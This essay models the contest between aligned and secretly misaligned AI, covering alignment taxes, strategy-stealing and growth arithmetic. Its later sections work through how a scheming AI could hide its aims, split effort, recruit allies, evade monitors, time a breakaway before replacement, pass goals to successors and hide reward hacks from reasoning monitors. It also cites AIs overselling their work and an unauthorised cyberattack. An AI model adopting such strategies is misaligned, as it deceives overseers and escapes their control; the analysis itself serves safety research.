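# Temporary handicaps of misaligned AI and the lasting cost of keeping AI aligned

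## The question and the ideas behind it

A misaligned AI is an AI system that is not trying to do what the people who build and use it want. Such systems could compete with people for influence over the future, and each side would have disadvantages. A misaligned AI that people can still switch off has to hide its aims and depends on people for power, chips and labour. People who want AI they can trust have to pay for the research, testing and supervision that keep it trustworthy. The AI's handicaps may be temporary while people's costs continue. The question is how this difference in timing affects each side's influence, and whether the early period can give humanity a lasting lead or only delays a later disadvantage.

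This debate is spread across forum posts, talks and papers, and no single text covers all of it. The sources deal with competition between aligned and unaligned AI, what must be given up to make AI safe, AI that could survive without people, and long-run growth.

In a hypothetical case set in 2026, a firm runs an AI system that writes its software and keeps its accounts. The system has an aim the firm would never approve, such as acquiring as much computing power as it can. If it pursued that aim openly, the firm would retrain it or shut it down. So it does the firm's work, but puts perhaps a twentieth of its effort into its own aim where nobody is likely to look. A second firm runs an equally capable system that does try to do what the firm wants. This firm cannot be sure of that, so it spends a tenth of its AI budget on overseeing the system, with staff who review its work, another model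 that monitors its actions, and tests before each release.

By 2036 the misaligned system controls its own data centres, factories and money. It no longer needs the firm's permission or engineers, and it puts all its capacity into its own aim, up from 5% in 2026. The second company still uses a tenth of its capacity to keep its AI aligned, which leaves 90% for its other work, the same share as in 2026.

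The 2026 half of the case has some basis, but the 2036 half is conjecture. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, describes how the tasks facing an AI that has escaped its owners conflict. The AI must hide, improve itself and gather money, computing power and allies, but a large training run, for example, makes it easier to notice. Milder misalignment is already common. According to Redwood Research's 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, today's systems oversell their work, play down or omit problems, and claim to have finished when they plainly have not, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. Passing off sloppy work as complete is still much less serious than having a hidden plan to gain power.

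### Misalignment, influence and the alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work supplies much of this debate's vocabulary, defined alignment in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and misaligned if it is not. This definition depends on the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges has made a mistake, but is still aligned if they were honestly trying to buy what the employer wanted.

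Here, the aligned side means people and the AI systems that do what those people want. The misaligned side means AI systems that openly or secretly pursue aims their developers and users do not share.

The two sides compete for flexible influence, which means money, computing power, territory and other resources whose use the holder can decide later. Flexibility matters because people do not know in detail what they want from the distant future. An AI with a fixed aim could start building towards it at once, while people would need time to think. Flexible influence lets people take that time without falling behind.

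The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the total cost of having aligned AI rather than the unaligned AI one could otherwise have. It includes extra developer time, extra computing power and any loss in performance. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists a talk by Christiano in August 2019 as the first recorded use. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The company in the example faces a tax between two extremes. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to use unaligned AI. At the other extreme, aligned systems would be useless, and anyone who insisted on alignment would have to do without AI.

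A transient handicap, by contrast, is a disadvantage that a misaligned AI has only while people can still stop it or it still needs them. It ends when the AI becomes autonomous, meaning that it no longer needs human permission or labour to keep running and growing. These two needs may end at different times. An AI might be too strong for anyone to shut down but still rely on people to make its chips, which is why the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has a separate term, self-sufficient AI, for systems that could carry on if every human died.

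### The strategy-stealing assumption

The usual starting point for thinking about such a contest leaves out taxes and handicaps. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) proposed that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence.

Christiano opens with an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Under the assumption, the AI should end up with 1% of the influence on average, though one might fear that it would take everything by being cleverer or more single-minded. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and each able to pursue influence as effectively as the AI. Each group should therefore end up with as much influence as the AI on average, giving humans 99%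 in total.

The name comes from game theory, where a "strategy-stealing" proof shows that in certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead. If the humans could copy the AI's strategy, they can do at least as well as copying would allow, and they are free to use a better strategy, such as acting together to shut the AI down.

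The example is based on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's model, each of n players chooses an action, and the rules turn those choices, together with some unknown fact about the environment, into a share for each player. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose a coalition contains at least a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. By the theorem, given what everyone else is doing, the coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

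The proof starts from the fact that at most n/k players are outside the coalition. The coalition can therefore form k − 1 teams, each the same size as the group of outsiders, perhaps with a few players left over. Each team draws its members' actions from the probability distribution that the outsiders use, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, the outsiders and the teams are k groups with the same expected share. All the shares add up to 1, so the outsiders' expected share is no more than 1/k. With k = 100, this gives Christiano's 99% and 1%.

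The coalition needs no special foresight to do this, because the guarantee holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. It also does not need to be better organised than its rival, because only the members of each small team have to coordinate. This answers the worry that a small group can keep secrets more easily than a large one.

The guarantee is weaker for narrow majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players falls short of two thirds, so only k = 2 applies and the theorem guarantees it only half of the shares. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of almost two thirds can get no more than half. So a modest lead may not be safe even in a perfectly symmetric contest.

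Taylor was also unsure what copying would mean outside the model. The coalition has to know something about its rival's strategy, and in the real world the right move depends on an agent's own situation. The coalition would therefore have to copy the rival's method for turning a situation into a plan for gathering resources, and Taylor did not find it obvious how to infer that method from the rival's behaviour. The model also treats the total as fixed, which critics of the assumption dispute.

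Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true but is a good approximation, and much of his post covers eleven ways it could fail. When Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the same forum, questioned the word "assumption" in the comments, Christiano replied that it was something to assume for the purpose of an argument. For instance, one might argue that a method of aligning AI would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Wei Dai also noted that the assumption concerns only how much flexible influence each side gets, and that saying this influence would lead to a good future is a further claim.

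Another of Wei Dai's objections concerns a lasting disadvantage of aligned AI. A corrigible AI, one that stays open to correction by its users, will defer to their mistakes, and people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. Users may also fail to understand a complex or subtle strategy and so be unable to adopt it. If that is right, the corrigibility that keeps the AI safe also makes it less competitive for as long as it remains corrigible.

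Christiano answered that the instructions he had in mind were broad, closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an order to start a car company. The deployed AI would judge the usefulness of resources with all the knowledge an unaligned AI has. Its users would stay in control without having to work out the strategy themselves. The exchange ended without agreement. If people can build the kind of AI Christiano describes, corrigibility need not add much to the tax, but if they cannot, part of the tax may be permanent.

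### What taxes and handicaps do to the symmetry

Taylor's proof works because every group gets the same return from the same action, and an alignment tax removes that equality. Suppose oversight reduces the gains of each of the 99 human groups by a tenth and doesn't reduce the AI's. The humans then gain 99 × 0.9 = 89.1 units for every unit the AI gains, so their share is 89.1/90.1, about 98.9% instead of 99%. If the two sides started even, the same tax would leave the aligned side with 0.9/1.9, about 47.4%. A one-time loss of this size would be tolerable, but the loss compounds if the tax slows the aligned side's growth year after year.

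A handicap on the misaligned side counteracts the tax. If hiding also reduces the AI's gains by a tenth, the ratio goes back to 99 to 1 and the symmetry returns, although both sides gain less than they could. A handicap larger than the tax gives the aligned side an advantage. With the figures from the invented case, and assuming for simplicity that influence gained is proportional to effort, the company would take about 95% of the two parties' new influence in 2026 (0.9 out of 0.95) and about 47% in 2036. The handicap offsets the tax only while both are in force, so the outcome depends on what happens before the handicap ends and on how long the tax continues afterward.

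### The delay argument and the time-buying argument

One can draw opposite conclusions from this. The delay argument runs as follows:

1. The handicaps on a misaligned AI end when it reaches autonomy.
2. The aligned side's alignment tax does not end then.
3. The two sides still compete afterwards.
4. Relative growth decides how much influence each side has in the long run.
5. Therefore early handicaps only postpone the aligned side's loss.

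The time-buying argument starts from the same early period:

1. The handicaps last long enough for the aligned side to make use of them.
2. In that time the aligned side can cut its alignment tax to almost nothing, or stop its rival.
3. Therefore early handicaps can settle the outcome.

Someone who holds the time-buying view can accept that the handicaps end at autonomy. Cutting the tax would make premise 2 of the delay argument false, or nearly so, and stopping the rival would make premise 3 false. They can also challenge premise 4, because an early lead might be too large for later growth to reverse. The two arguments therefore disagree over whether the handicaps give the aligned side decisive time, meaning enough time to secure a lead that later differences in growth cannot undo.

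Whether the tax ends is already disputed. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) separates safety problems that have a lasting solution that takes few resources, as error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, from problems like computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack and the work never stops. Many problems combine the two. Cotton-Barratt expects these to have a peak tax, the highest ever needed, and then a long-run tax, the level it settles at once the technology is mature. Even a tiny long-run tax would satisfy premise 2 of the delay argument, but it might take a very long time to matter.

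*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues that the average overhead of safety stays small if developers reserve the costly systems for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. This is a reply to the standard objection that a laboratory that pays for costly safety measures loses business to one that does not. It helps only if developers can tell in advance which tasks carry that risk.

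Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, raises the worry that having good values may itself be a competitive disadvantage. People who care about consciousness, beauty or the prevention of suffering may have to devote resources to those things, while a "locust-like" rival that values only growth and power would not. Solving alignment as a technical problem would not remove this disadvantage.

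The time-buying argument also has problems. If a misaligned AI hides well, people have little reason to hurry, so the aligned side may waste the period in which it is ahead. The aligned side also has to find the misaligned AI before it can stop it. The next sections examine the premises of both arguments, beginning with how temporary and lasting handicaps change each side's share.

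## How temporary and lasting costs change each side's share

### Level costs and growth costs

A level cost cuts a side's influence once, by some fraction. A growth cost slows a side's growth for as long as it lasts, so the loss compounds. An alignment tax could be either, and its long-run effect depends largely on which it is.

Suppose two sides each double their influence every 17 months, but the aligned side spends a year testing its AI before putting it to work and does not grow in that time. At the end of the year, the ratio of its influence to its rival's is about 61% of what it was. This large loss happens only once, because both sides then grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant.

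*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, gives an example of a growth cost. An investor with $100 accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm. The firm triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles theirs. The investor has 40% of the combined money after one year and less than 2% after ten years.

Economists make the same distinction for whole countries. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, separates "growth effects", which change an economy's long-run growth rate, from "level effects", which raise or lower its output path without changing that rate. For example, gradually removing an inefficiency that had cost 5% of output would add half a percentage point to annual growth for ten years, after which growth would return to its earlier rate. Lucas uses this distinction to explain why centrally planned economies could waste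 a great deal and still grow about as fast as market economies.

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which Lucas reviews, even a higher savings rate has only a level effect. A society that saves more ends up richer but does not grow faster in the long run, because each extra machine adds less when there are no extra workers to use it. By the same reasoning, a firm that invests less because it spends a tenth of its AI budget on oversight would end up somewhat poorer than its rival but would then grow at the same rate.

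Full automation could change this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that once AI and robots can do all the work, machines stay useful as they multiply, and owners who keep saving more than others pull further and further ahead. Until now, capital accumulation has tended to correct itself by lowering the return on capital and raising wages. Without that correction, and without heavy taxes on capital or shocks such as wars, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition and then saved and invested the most.

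Technical progress that removes the need for human labour could hurt the aligned side in two ways. It would remove one of misaligned AI's main handicaps, its dependence on human workers. It could also turn the alignment tax from a cost that lowers the level of output into one that lowers its growth rate, because lower investment means slower growth in an economy that does not need human labour. The effect on growth would depend largely on what people gave up to pay the tax. Growth would slow if the money would otherwise have built more data centres, but not if people would have spent it on holidays.

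### A model of the two sides

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how the two kinds of cost interact. Let A be the aligned side's influence and M the misaligned side's. Without any costs, both would grow at a continuous rate g. The aligned side always loses a fraction τ of its growth rate to the alignment tax, so it grows at g(1 − τ). The misaligned side loses a fraction h of its growth rate until it reaches autonomy at time T, so it grows at g(1 − h) before T and at g afterwards.

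Let L be the natural logarithm of the ratio A/M. L is zero when the sides are equal and positive when the aligned side is ahead. It changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates, which is g(h − τ) before T and −gτ after it. Adding up these changes gives:

L(t) = L(0) + g·h·min(t, T) − g·τ·t

Here min(t, T) means the smaller of t and T. The handicap's contribution stops growing once t reaches T, while the loss from the tax keeps growing with t.

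The sides reach parity when L falls to zero. If that happens after T, setting L(t) to zero and solving for t gives:

t = L(0)/(g·τ) + h·T/τ

The first term is how long the aligned side's initial lead would last without the handicap, and h·T/τ is the time the handicap adds. This added time does not depend on g, because faster growth increases the handicap's benefit and the tax's damage in the same proportion.

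Suppose the aligned side starts with 99 times as much influence as its rival, as in Christiano's example. Let g be 0.5 a year, so that a side with neither handicap nor tax doubles its influence about every 17 months. Let the handicap reduce the misaligned side's growth by 40% for five years (h = 0.4, T = 5), and let the tax reduce the aligned side's growth by 5% permanently (τ = 0.05). Without the handicap, the two sides would reach parity after about 184 years. The handicap delays parity by 0.4 × 5/0.05 = 40 years, to about 224 years. If the sides start with equal shares, the aligned side gains a lead during the handicap but loses it by year 40.

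The table gives the aligned side's share of the two sides' combined influence.

| Year | Start at 99 to 1, with handicap | Start at 99 to 1, no handicap | Equal start, with handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 96.6% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 95.7% | 89.0% | 18.2% |
| 200 | 64.5% | 40.0% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

With a constant tax, the delay argument is right about the direction. Each year of handicap delays parity by h/τ = 8 years, and no handicap of finite length can prevent it. Even if the misaligned side could not grow at all for its first five years, parity would come only 100 years later than without a handicap.

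How long the initial lead lasts does depend on g. At 3% growth a year, which is closer to what people are used to, a lead of 99 to 1 would last about 3,060 years, not counting the extra 40 from the handicap. If g were 2 a year, the lead would last only 46 years, and the handicap would provide nearly half of the total time. Early handicaps therefore matter more, relative to the initial lead, when growth is very fast, although T might also be shorter then.

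Growth at 0.5 a year for 224 years would multiply a side's resources by more than 10^48. Physical limits would almost certainly stop that growth first, so the 224 years is not a forecast.

### If the tax falls or growth stops

The delay argument depends on the tax continuing, but the model can also include a tax that falls. Suppose τ starts at 0.2, four times as high as before, and halves every two years. Over all future time, the tax adds up to 0.2 × 2/ln 2, or about 0.58, so the aligned side loses the equivalent of about seven months of untaxed growth. Multiplying by g gives a total reduction in L of about 0.29. The ratio of aligned to misaligned influence therefore settles at about 75% of what it would have been without the tax.

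If the aligned side starts ahead by 99 to 1, the tax leaves it ahead by about 74 to 1, even if the misaligned side has no handicap. If the two sides start with equal shares, the tax alone would leave the aligned side with 43%. If the misaligned side also has the five-year handicap, it loses h·T = 2 years of growth, more than three times what the aligned side loses. The aligned side then ends with about 67% and keeps that share. A temporary handicap can therefore have a permanent effect, as the time-buying argument requires, if the aligned side's total tax over all time is smaller than h·T.

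Halving every two years is an optimistic assumption that needs to be tested against real alignment taxes. Even a small permanent tax would change the result. If the tax started at 20% and settled at 1%, an aligned side that started even and benefited from the misaligned side's temporary handicap would lose its lead after about 145 years. If it started ahead 99 to 1, its lead would last about 1,060 years.

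The tax might also fall towards zero so slowly that its total grows without limit, as it would if it were 0.2 divided by one plus the number of years that have passed. The misaligned side would eventually overtake, but with g at 0.5 it would need about 10^20 years to overcome a lead of 99 to 1. That is billions of times the present age of the universe, so the overtaking would have no practical importance.

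An end to growth limits the damage too. Suppose both sides stop growing when a side without costs would have doubled 40 times, growing about a trillionfold. With a 5% tax, the aligned side would have had two fewer doublings, so its ratio to the other side would be a quarter of its starting value, falling from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1. It would still have 96% of the total, and the ratio would then stay fixed because a tax on growth has no effect once growth stops.

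A level cost also leaves the ratio fixed once the aligned side has absorbed it, since it subtracts a set amount from L. That amount can still be large, and Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about whether people could accept a large one-time loss.

### Saving less than a rival

People also want to live well now, which leaves less for long-term influence. Christiano gives an example in which humans invest a tenth of their resources for the long term while an unaligned AI invests everything. If the AI starts with 1 of the world's 100 units of resources, it invests 1 unit and humans invest 9.9, so its share of long-run influence rises from 1% to about 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage that does not change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing.

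Wei Dai found this too glib, because people might conclude after enough reflection that they should have cared much more about the long term than they did. In that case, the loss would be a mistake by their own standards, not simply a reflection of what they want. Even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could then mean losing much of the universe's potential value, and Dai was not sure the advantage would come only once.

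The model supports that doubt. In Christiano's example, humans set aside a tenth of their resources, and that tenth grows as fast as the AI's. If growth instead depended on humans reinvesting their returns, and they reinvested only a tenth each year, their growth rate would fall by 90%. With g at 0.5, they would lose a lead of 99 to 1 in about ten years. Elsewhere in the discussion, Dai raised the possibility that people's preferences are inconsistent over time. For instance, someone who always plans to start saving next year may repeatedly incur what looks like a one-time cost.

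Christiano replied that he did worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future. He was most concerned that they might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, instead of simply dropping out of the competition. If people who control 50 of the humans' 99 units spend them on themselves, the remaining humans still lead the AI by 49 to 1, but if those people give the 50 units to the AI, the remaining humans trail it by 49 to 51. Christiano accepted that this was another way for strategy-stealing to fail and that it probably belonged in his post.

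### Small differences between investors

Economists have similarly asked whether investors who are slightly more patient or better informed than others end up with all the wealth. The idea that markets move wealth towards better decision-makers is called the market selection hypothesis.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of it for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. Whether a person keeps a share of consumption or dwindles to nothing depends entirely on their patience and beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out a simple case, in which total resources stay within fixed bounds and chance events follow the same odds in every period. They give each trader i a survival index:

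s_i = log β_i − I_i

Here β_i is the trader's discount factor, the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. I_i measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero when the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

The mathematics closely resembles that of the share model. For two traders with logarithmic utility, the log of the ratio of their consumption changes each period, on average, by the difference between their indices. Their starting wealth adds a constant, like L(0), and a steady difference eventually outweighs any constant.

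Suppose two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes it comes up heads 60% of the time. The mistaken trader's index is about 0.02 lower than the other's. Even starting with 99 times as much wealth, the mistaken trader would lose the lead after about 225 tosses at the average rate of drift.

These results support the claim that small lasting differences can decide the long-run outcome, but they depend on conditions that may not hold in a contest with AI. One condition is that total resources are limited. Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy, the index also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a trader. If the economy grows fast enough, a trader who would have vanished without growth can end up with nearly all the wealth. An AI that valued the billionth factory as much as the first would gain from this, since growth would give it little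 reason to consume early, whereas people expecting to be much richer later might prefer to spend more now.

Incomplete markets can produce the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Blume and Easley describe an example where one trader correctly expects an asset to double in value each period and another wrongly expects it to triple. The optimist saves more, and no security lets the better-informed trader bet against the error, so by the tenth period the trader with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of the pair's wealth. Drawing on research on investment rules, Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, conclude more generally that a trader who alone uses the rule with the fastest expected growth in wealth share eventually owns everything, and that others can lose out even when their rules are rational. A misaligned AI could therefore win by accumulating wealth faster,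 even if its beliefs about the world were less accurate.

Selection can also be very slow. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a market where some investors have wrong beliefs about how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs cannot survive in the long run, but Yan found the process "excessively slow" under realistic values. Slight differences in preferences could even let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. This weakens the delay argument, which needs the difference in growth to be in the right direction and last long enough to matter.

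### Conflict, theft and hidden rivals

The share model assumes that each side grows without interfering with the other, much as investors in these markets honour their contracts, but misaligned AI might steal. When one side is far ahead, theft changes the ratio much more than a small tax does. If the aligned side leads by 99 to 1 and the misaligned side steals one unit from it, the lead falls to 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. At the growth rate used earlier, a permanent 5% tax would take about 28 years to reduce the lead that much.

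Detection can suddenly change the ratio in the other direction. If people find a misaligned system while they can still shut it down, M might fall to zero, and later growth rates would no longer matter. The model also treats the tax as a pure loss, although oversight is part of what forces a misaligned AI to hide. Cutting the tax to zero for the first five years would add 0.125 to L. But if weaker oversight let the misaligned side's handicap fall from 40% to 10% of its growth, L would fall by 0.75, six times as much. Safety spending may therefore raise L on balance even though it slows the aligned side's growth, at least until T.

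Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total of resources, but open conflict could destroy resources as well as move them from one side to the other. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, listed ways for a group to gain when the total can change. A group could bargain by threatening to destroy things that others value, which the model does not include. A small group also has less reason to contribute to shared goods, such as a lower risk of extinction, although it benefits from them as much as anyone. An AI with 1% of the world's resources might leave everyone else to provide them. This would affect the aligned side much like an additional tax.

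Growth in the model is also smooth, so neither side can go bankrupt after a run of bad luck. Blume and Easley discuss work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps its reserves below a ceiling and pays out the rest, so a long enough series of losses will eventually ruin it. Firms that keep more of their earnings have some chance of surviving indefinitely. An aligned side that spent its surplus on present wants could be vulnerable in the same way, even if its average growth matched its rival's.

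Most seriously, the model assumes people know which resources belong to which side. A misaligned AI that hides its aims may be running the aligned side's factories, research and security. Suppose people appear to control 99% of all resources, but secretly misaligned systems run 30% of that share and could keep it. The true ratio is then about 69 to 31. With the same growth, tax and handicap as before, the two sides would reach parity after about 73 years instead of 224. Whenever people put one of these systems in charge of a new data centre, they would be adding to their rival's influence while believing they were adding to their own.

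## What hiding its aims costs a misaligned AI, and when that cost ends

The share model gave the misaligned side one handicap, a 40% cut in growth for five years, without specifying its source. Part of a real handicap would come from needing human labour, and the rest from hiding. Hiding takes effort and resources, deprives a misaligned AI of allies, and exposes it to discovery and replacement. These disadvantages differ greatly in size.

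### Work, resources and allies

In the hypothetical case from 2026, the misaligned system put 5% of its effort into its own aim and 95% into its owner's business. If the owner keeps everything that work earns, the effort spent on the business is probably the system's largest loss from hiding. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examined whether AI systems might behave well in training only to gain power later. While hiding, such a system may also do alignment research whose results people can check, and so help them learn to control systems like itself.

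Some of the work a misaligned AI does while hiding its aims could later serve those aims, though. A system that runs its owner's data centres well will probably be given more to run. If it could keep them when it broke away, its years of service would have set it back little. How much it loses depends on how much of what it builds stays with the owner afterwards, and nobody can know that in advance.

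An AI that hides its aims also cannot buy chips in its own name, hire staff for its own purposes or ask a government for legal rights. How much this matters depends on the aim. Most firms want more computing power, so a system that wants it too can argue openly for new data centres on the firm's behalf. A system that wanted to cover farmland with useless machinery could not present its aim as something the firm needs.

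A misaligned AI that hides its aims has more trouble finding allies. To recruit another AI, it has to reveal something about itself to a system that may be aligned and may report it. Suppose one in five of the systems it could approach would report it. After three approaches, the chance that none has reported it is 0.8³, or about 51%. Carlsmith counts coordination as an extra difficulty for any takeover that needs several AIs. But copies of one model may share an aim from the start, and Carlsmith also worried that different systems might have similar motivations by default. The handicap is therefore large for a system with unusual aims and few copies, but could be small for one that already runs in thousands of places.

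### The extra reasoning

An AI that hides its aims has to do extra thinking, which an honest system can spend on its task. Carlsmith distinguished three kinds of this thinking. The AI has to work out that behaving well now serves its aims later. It has to keep checking whether it should stop behaving well. If it also sabotages people's work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent.

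The first kind looks small. Carlsmith imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and supposed that it needs ten of those steps to conclude that it should behave well. That would use about 0.1% of its computing power. In the share model, a 0.1% cut in growth for five years would leave the misaligned side about 0.25% smaller. Carlsmith called the calculation hazy, and the true figure could be lower, since a system with memory might reach the conclusion once and store it.

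A misaligned AI has a harder time checking for an opportunity to act if people are setting traps. Carlsmith compared its position to planning a theft or a coup in a surveillance state where the police try to trick citizens into crime and control much of what citizens can find out. If the AI waits too long, people have time to solve alignment. If it spends too much thought on escape, it does worse at its task and training penalises it.

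Sabotage takes even more effort than feigning loyalty. A spy in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, could feign loyalty by doing exactly what a loyal employee would do, but a spy who damaged the work also had to avoid being caught. A misaligned AI can avoid this extra effort by doing nothing for its own aim until it breaks away. That takes almost no thought, but it may be the slowest way to gain influence, because the AI gives up even the 5% of effort it spends on its own aim in the hypothetical case.

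All of these handicaps shrink as the AI becomes more capable than its overseers, much as an adult can easily bluff children in a game. Even so, Carlsmith thought in 2023 that the extra reasoning needed to hide aims might lead training to favour honest systems. He gave a rough estimate of 25% for the chance that a somewhat better-than-human system, trained with the standard methods of the time, would behave well in substantial part to gain power later.

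Researchers can now begin to measure some of what Carlsmith had to guess. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework for calculating which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a system for its results. But the method needs a way to tell which systems have the trait, and that is hardest when the trait is a well-hidden aim.

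### The chance of being caught

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule raises the agent's expected reward if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. For example, if the agent gains 5 points from a violation and loses 100 when caught, the monitor must catch more than one violation in twenty for violations to lower its expected reward. Baum argues that further training can make the agent better at avoiding detection, which lowers the expected penalty.

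An AI with long-term plans could lose much more than points if it is discovered. If people had a 10% chance of discovering it each year, it would have a 59% chance of remaining hidden for five years. Averaged over all outcomes, that risk would reduce its influence about as much as losing a fifth of its growth, at the growth rate of 0.5 a year used earlier. The average is misleading, though, because after five years people would face either no rival or one at full strength.

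Running many copies of a misaligned AI increases the risk that it will be caught. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing its aims in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. Since the copies share the same flaw, people who caught one would have reason to withdraw them all.

Discovery also makes hiding harder for later systems. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, in what the company calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. During the pause it improved the isolation of its training systems, expanded monitoring and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back certain larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one of them on August 28. The delay was part of the developer's alignment tax. A misaligned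 system in training at the time would have faced closer supervision from then on.

### Replacement by a successor

Developers also retire models that have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning, rather than wait until it is sure.

Suppose a misaligned AI would have a 2% chance of success if it acted today and a 60% chance in three years, but its developer releases a new model every six months. If each successor has a 50% chance of sharing its predecessor's aim, the aim has only a 1.6% chance of surviving six replacements. Waiting therefore gives about a 0.9% chance of success, so the AI does better by acting now, even though it will almost certainly fail. If each successor instead has an 80% chance of sharing the aim, waiting gives about a 16% chance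 of success, eight times the chance from acting now.

Replacement is thus a severe handicap for a misaligned system unless its successors will share its aims, in which case the handicap is minor. A severe handicap can also become a minor one. Ord has warned that a model that schemes while helping to design its successor could pass on its objectives, so that one misaligned model compromises a whole line of them. Models would then have much less reason to act before they are replaced, and people would lose the early, clumsy attempts that might have warned them.

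The argument also assumes that the AI knows roughly when its developer will replace it, cares about what happens afterwards and wants enough influence to make a 2% chance worth taking. An AI with modest aims might do better to keep working.

### Safety measures that both sides pay for

The share model applied the alignment tax only to the aligned side. This overstates the aligned side's disadvantage while the misaligned AI is still hiding its aims, because developers do not know which systems are misaligned and have to treat them all alike. For example, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, monitoring of everything they do, including their written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it. These measures would also apply to a secretly misaligned model.

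In the hypothetical case, the firm with the misaligned system spent nothing on oversight. If that firm also spent a tenth of its AI budget on oversight, the system would have 5% of the remaining nine tenths, or 4.5% of the total, for its own aim. The other firm's lead in new influence would rise from 18:1 to 20:1.

The same correction to the share model is simple. If both sides pay the tax until time T, when the misaligned AI breaks away, the tax has no effect on their ratio until then. Using the earlier symbols, the time to parity becomes:

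t = L(0)/(g·τ) + h·T/τ + T

The only change is the extra T at the end. With a 99 to 1 lead and five years of hiding, parity moves from about year 224 to year 229. If the tax is constant and the same for both sides, hiding delays parity by exactly as long as the hiding lasts. The delay is longer if the tax starts high and later declines, because both sides then bear the tax in the years when it is highest.

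Having to hide its aims would handicap a misaligned AI much less if its developer were careless, or if it had copied itself to computers nobody was watching. In the second case, it would have to keep those computers secret.

Oversight also slows a misaligned AI that is hiding its aims, so cutting oversight can speed up both the developer and the AI. Suppose a developer gains one percentage point of growth by reviewing less of its systems' work. If the hidden AI is at another company and does no oversight of its own, the developer gains on it only if the cut reduces the AI's handicap by less than one point. If the AI is inside the same company, the cut doesn't help at all, because the AI gains the same point and may also face less risk of being caught.

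If the developer switches to a cheaper oversight tool that catches as much as the old one, the alignment tax falls and the misaligned AI's handicap stays in place. Dropping checks because nothing has gone wrong also lowers the tax, but it reduces the handicap too, and the choice would look safe if the misalignment were well hidden. Once an AI has broken away, oversight of the remaining systems no longer restrains it, but the aligned side may still have to spend resources on that oversight.

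### Evidence from 2026

If hiding were a large handicap, we would expect AI systems to find it hard to conceal misbehaviour even on single tasks. A Google training run gives some evidence against this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally reached a model's written reasoning.

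According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words connected with such hacks became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

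Hiding its shortcuts this way did not disadvantage the model, because training rewarded it. The model did not need a plan to do this, since it would have lost fewer points if it merely happened to write less about its shortcuts. This is evidence against any general claim that hiding takes a lot of effort. But the run was small and did not feed into any production model, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Google could also count the shortcuts the model left out of its reasoning by looking at its solutions.

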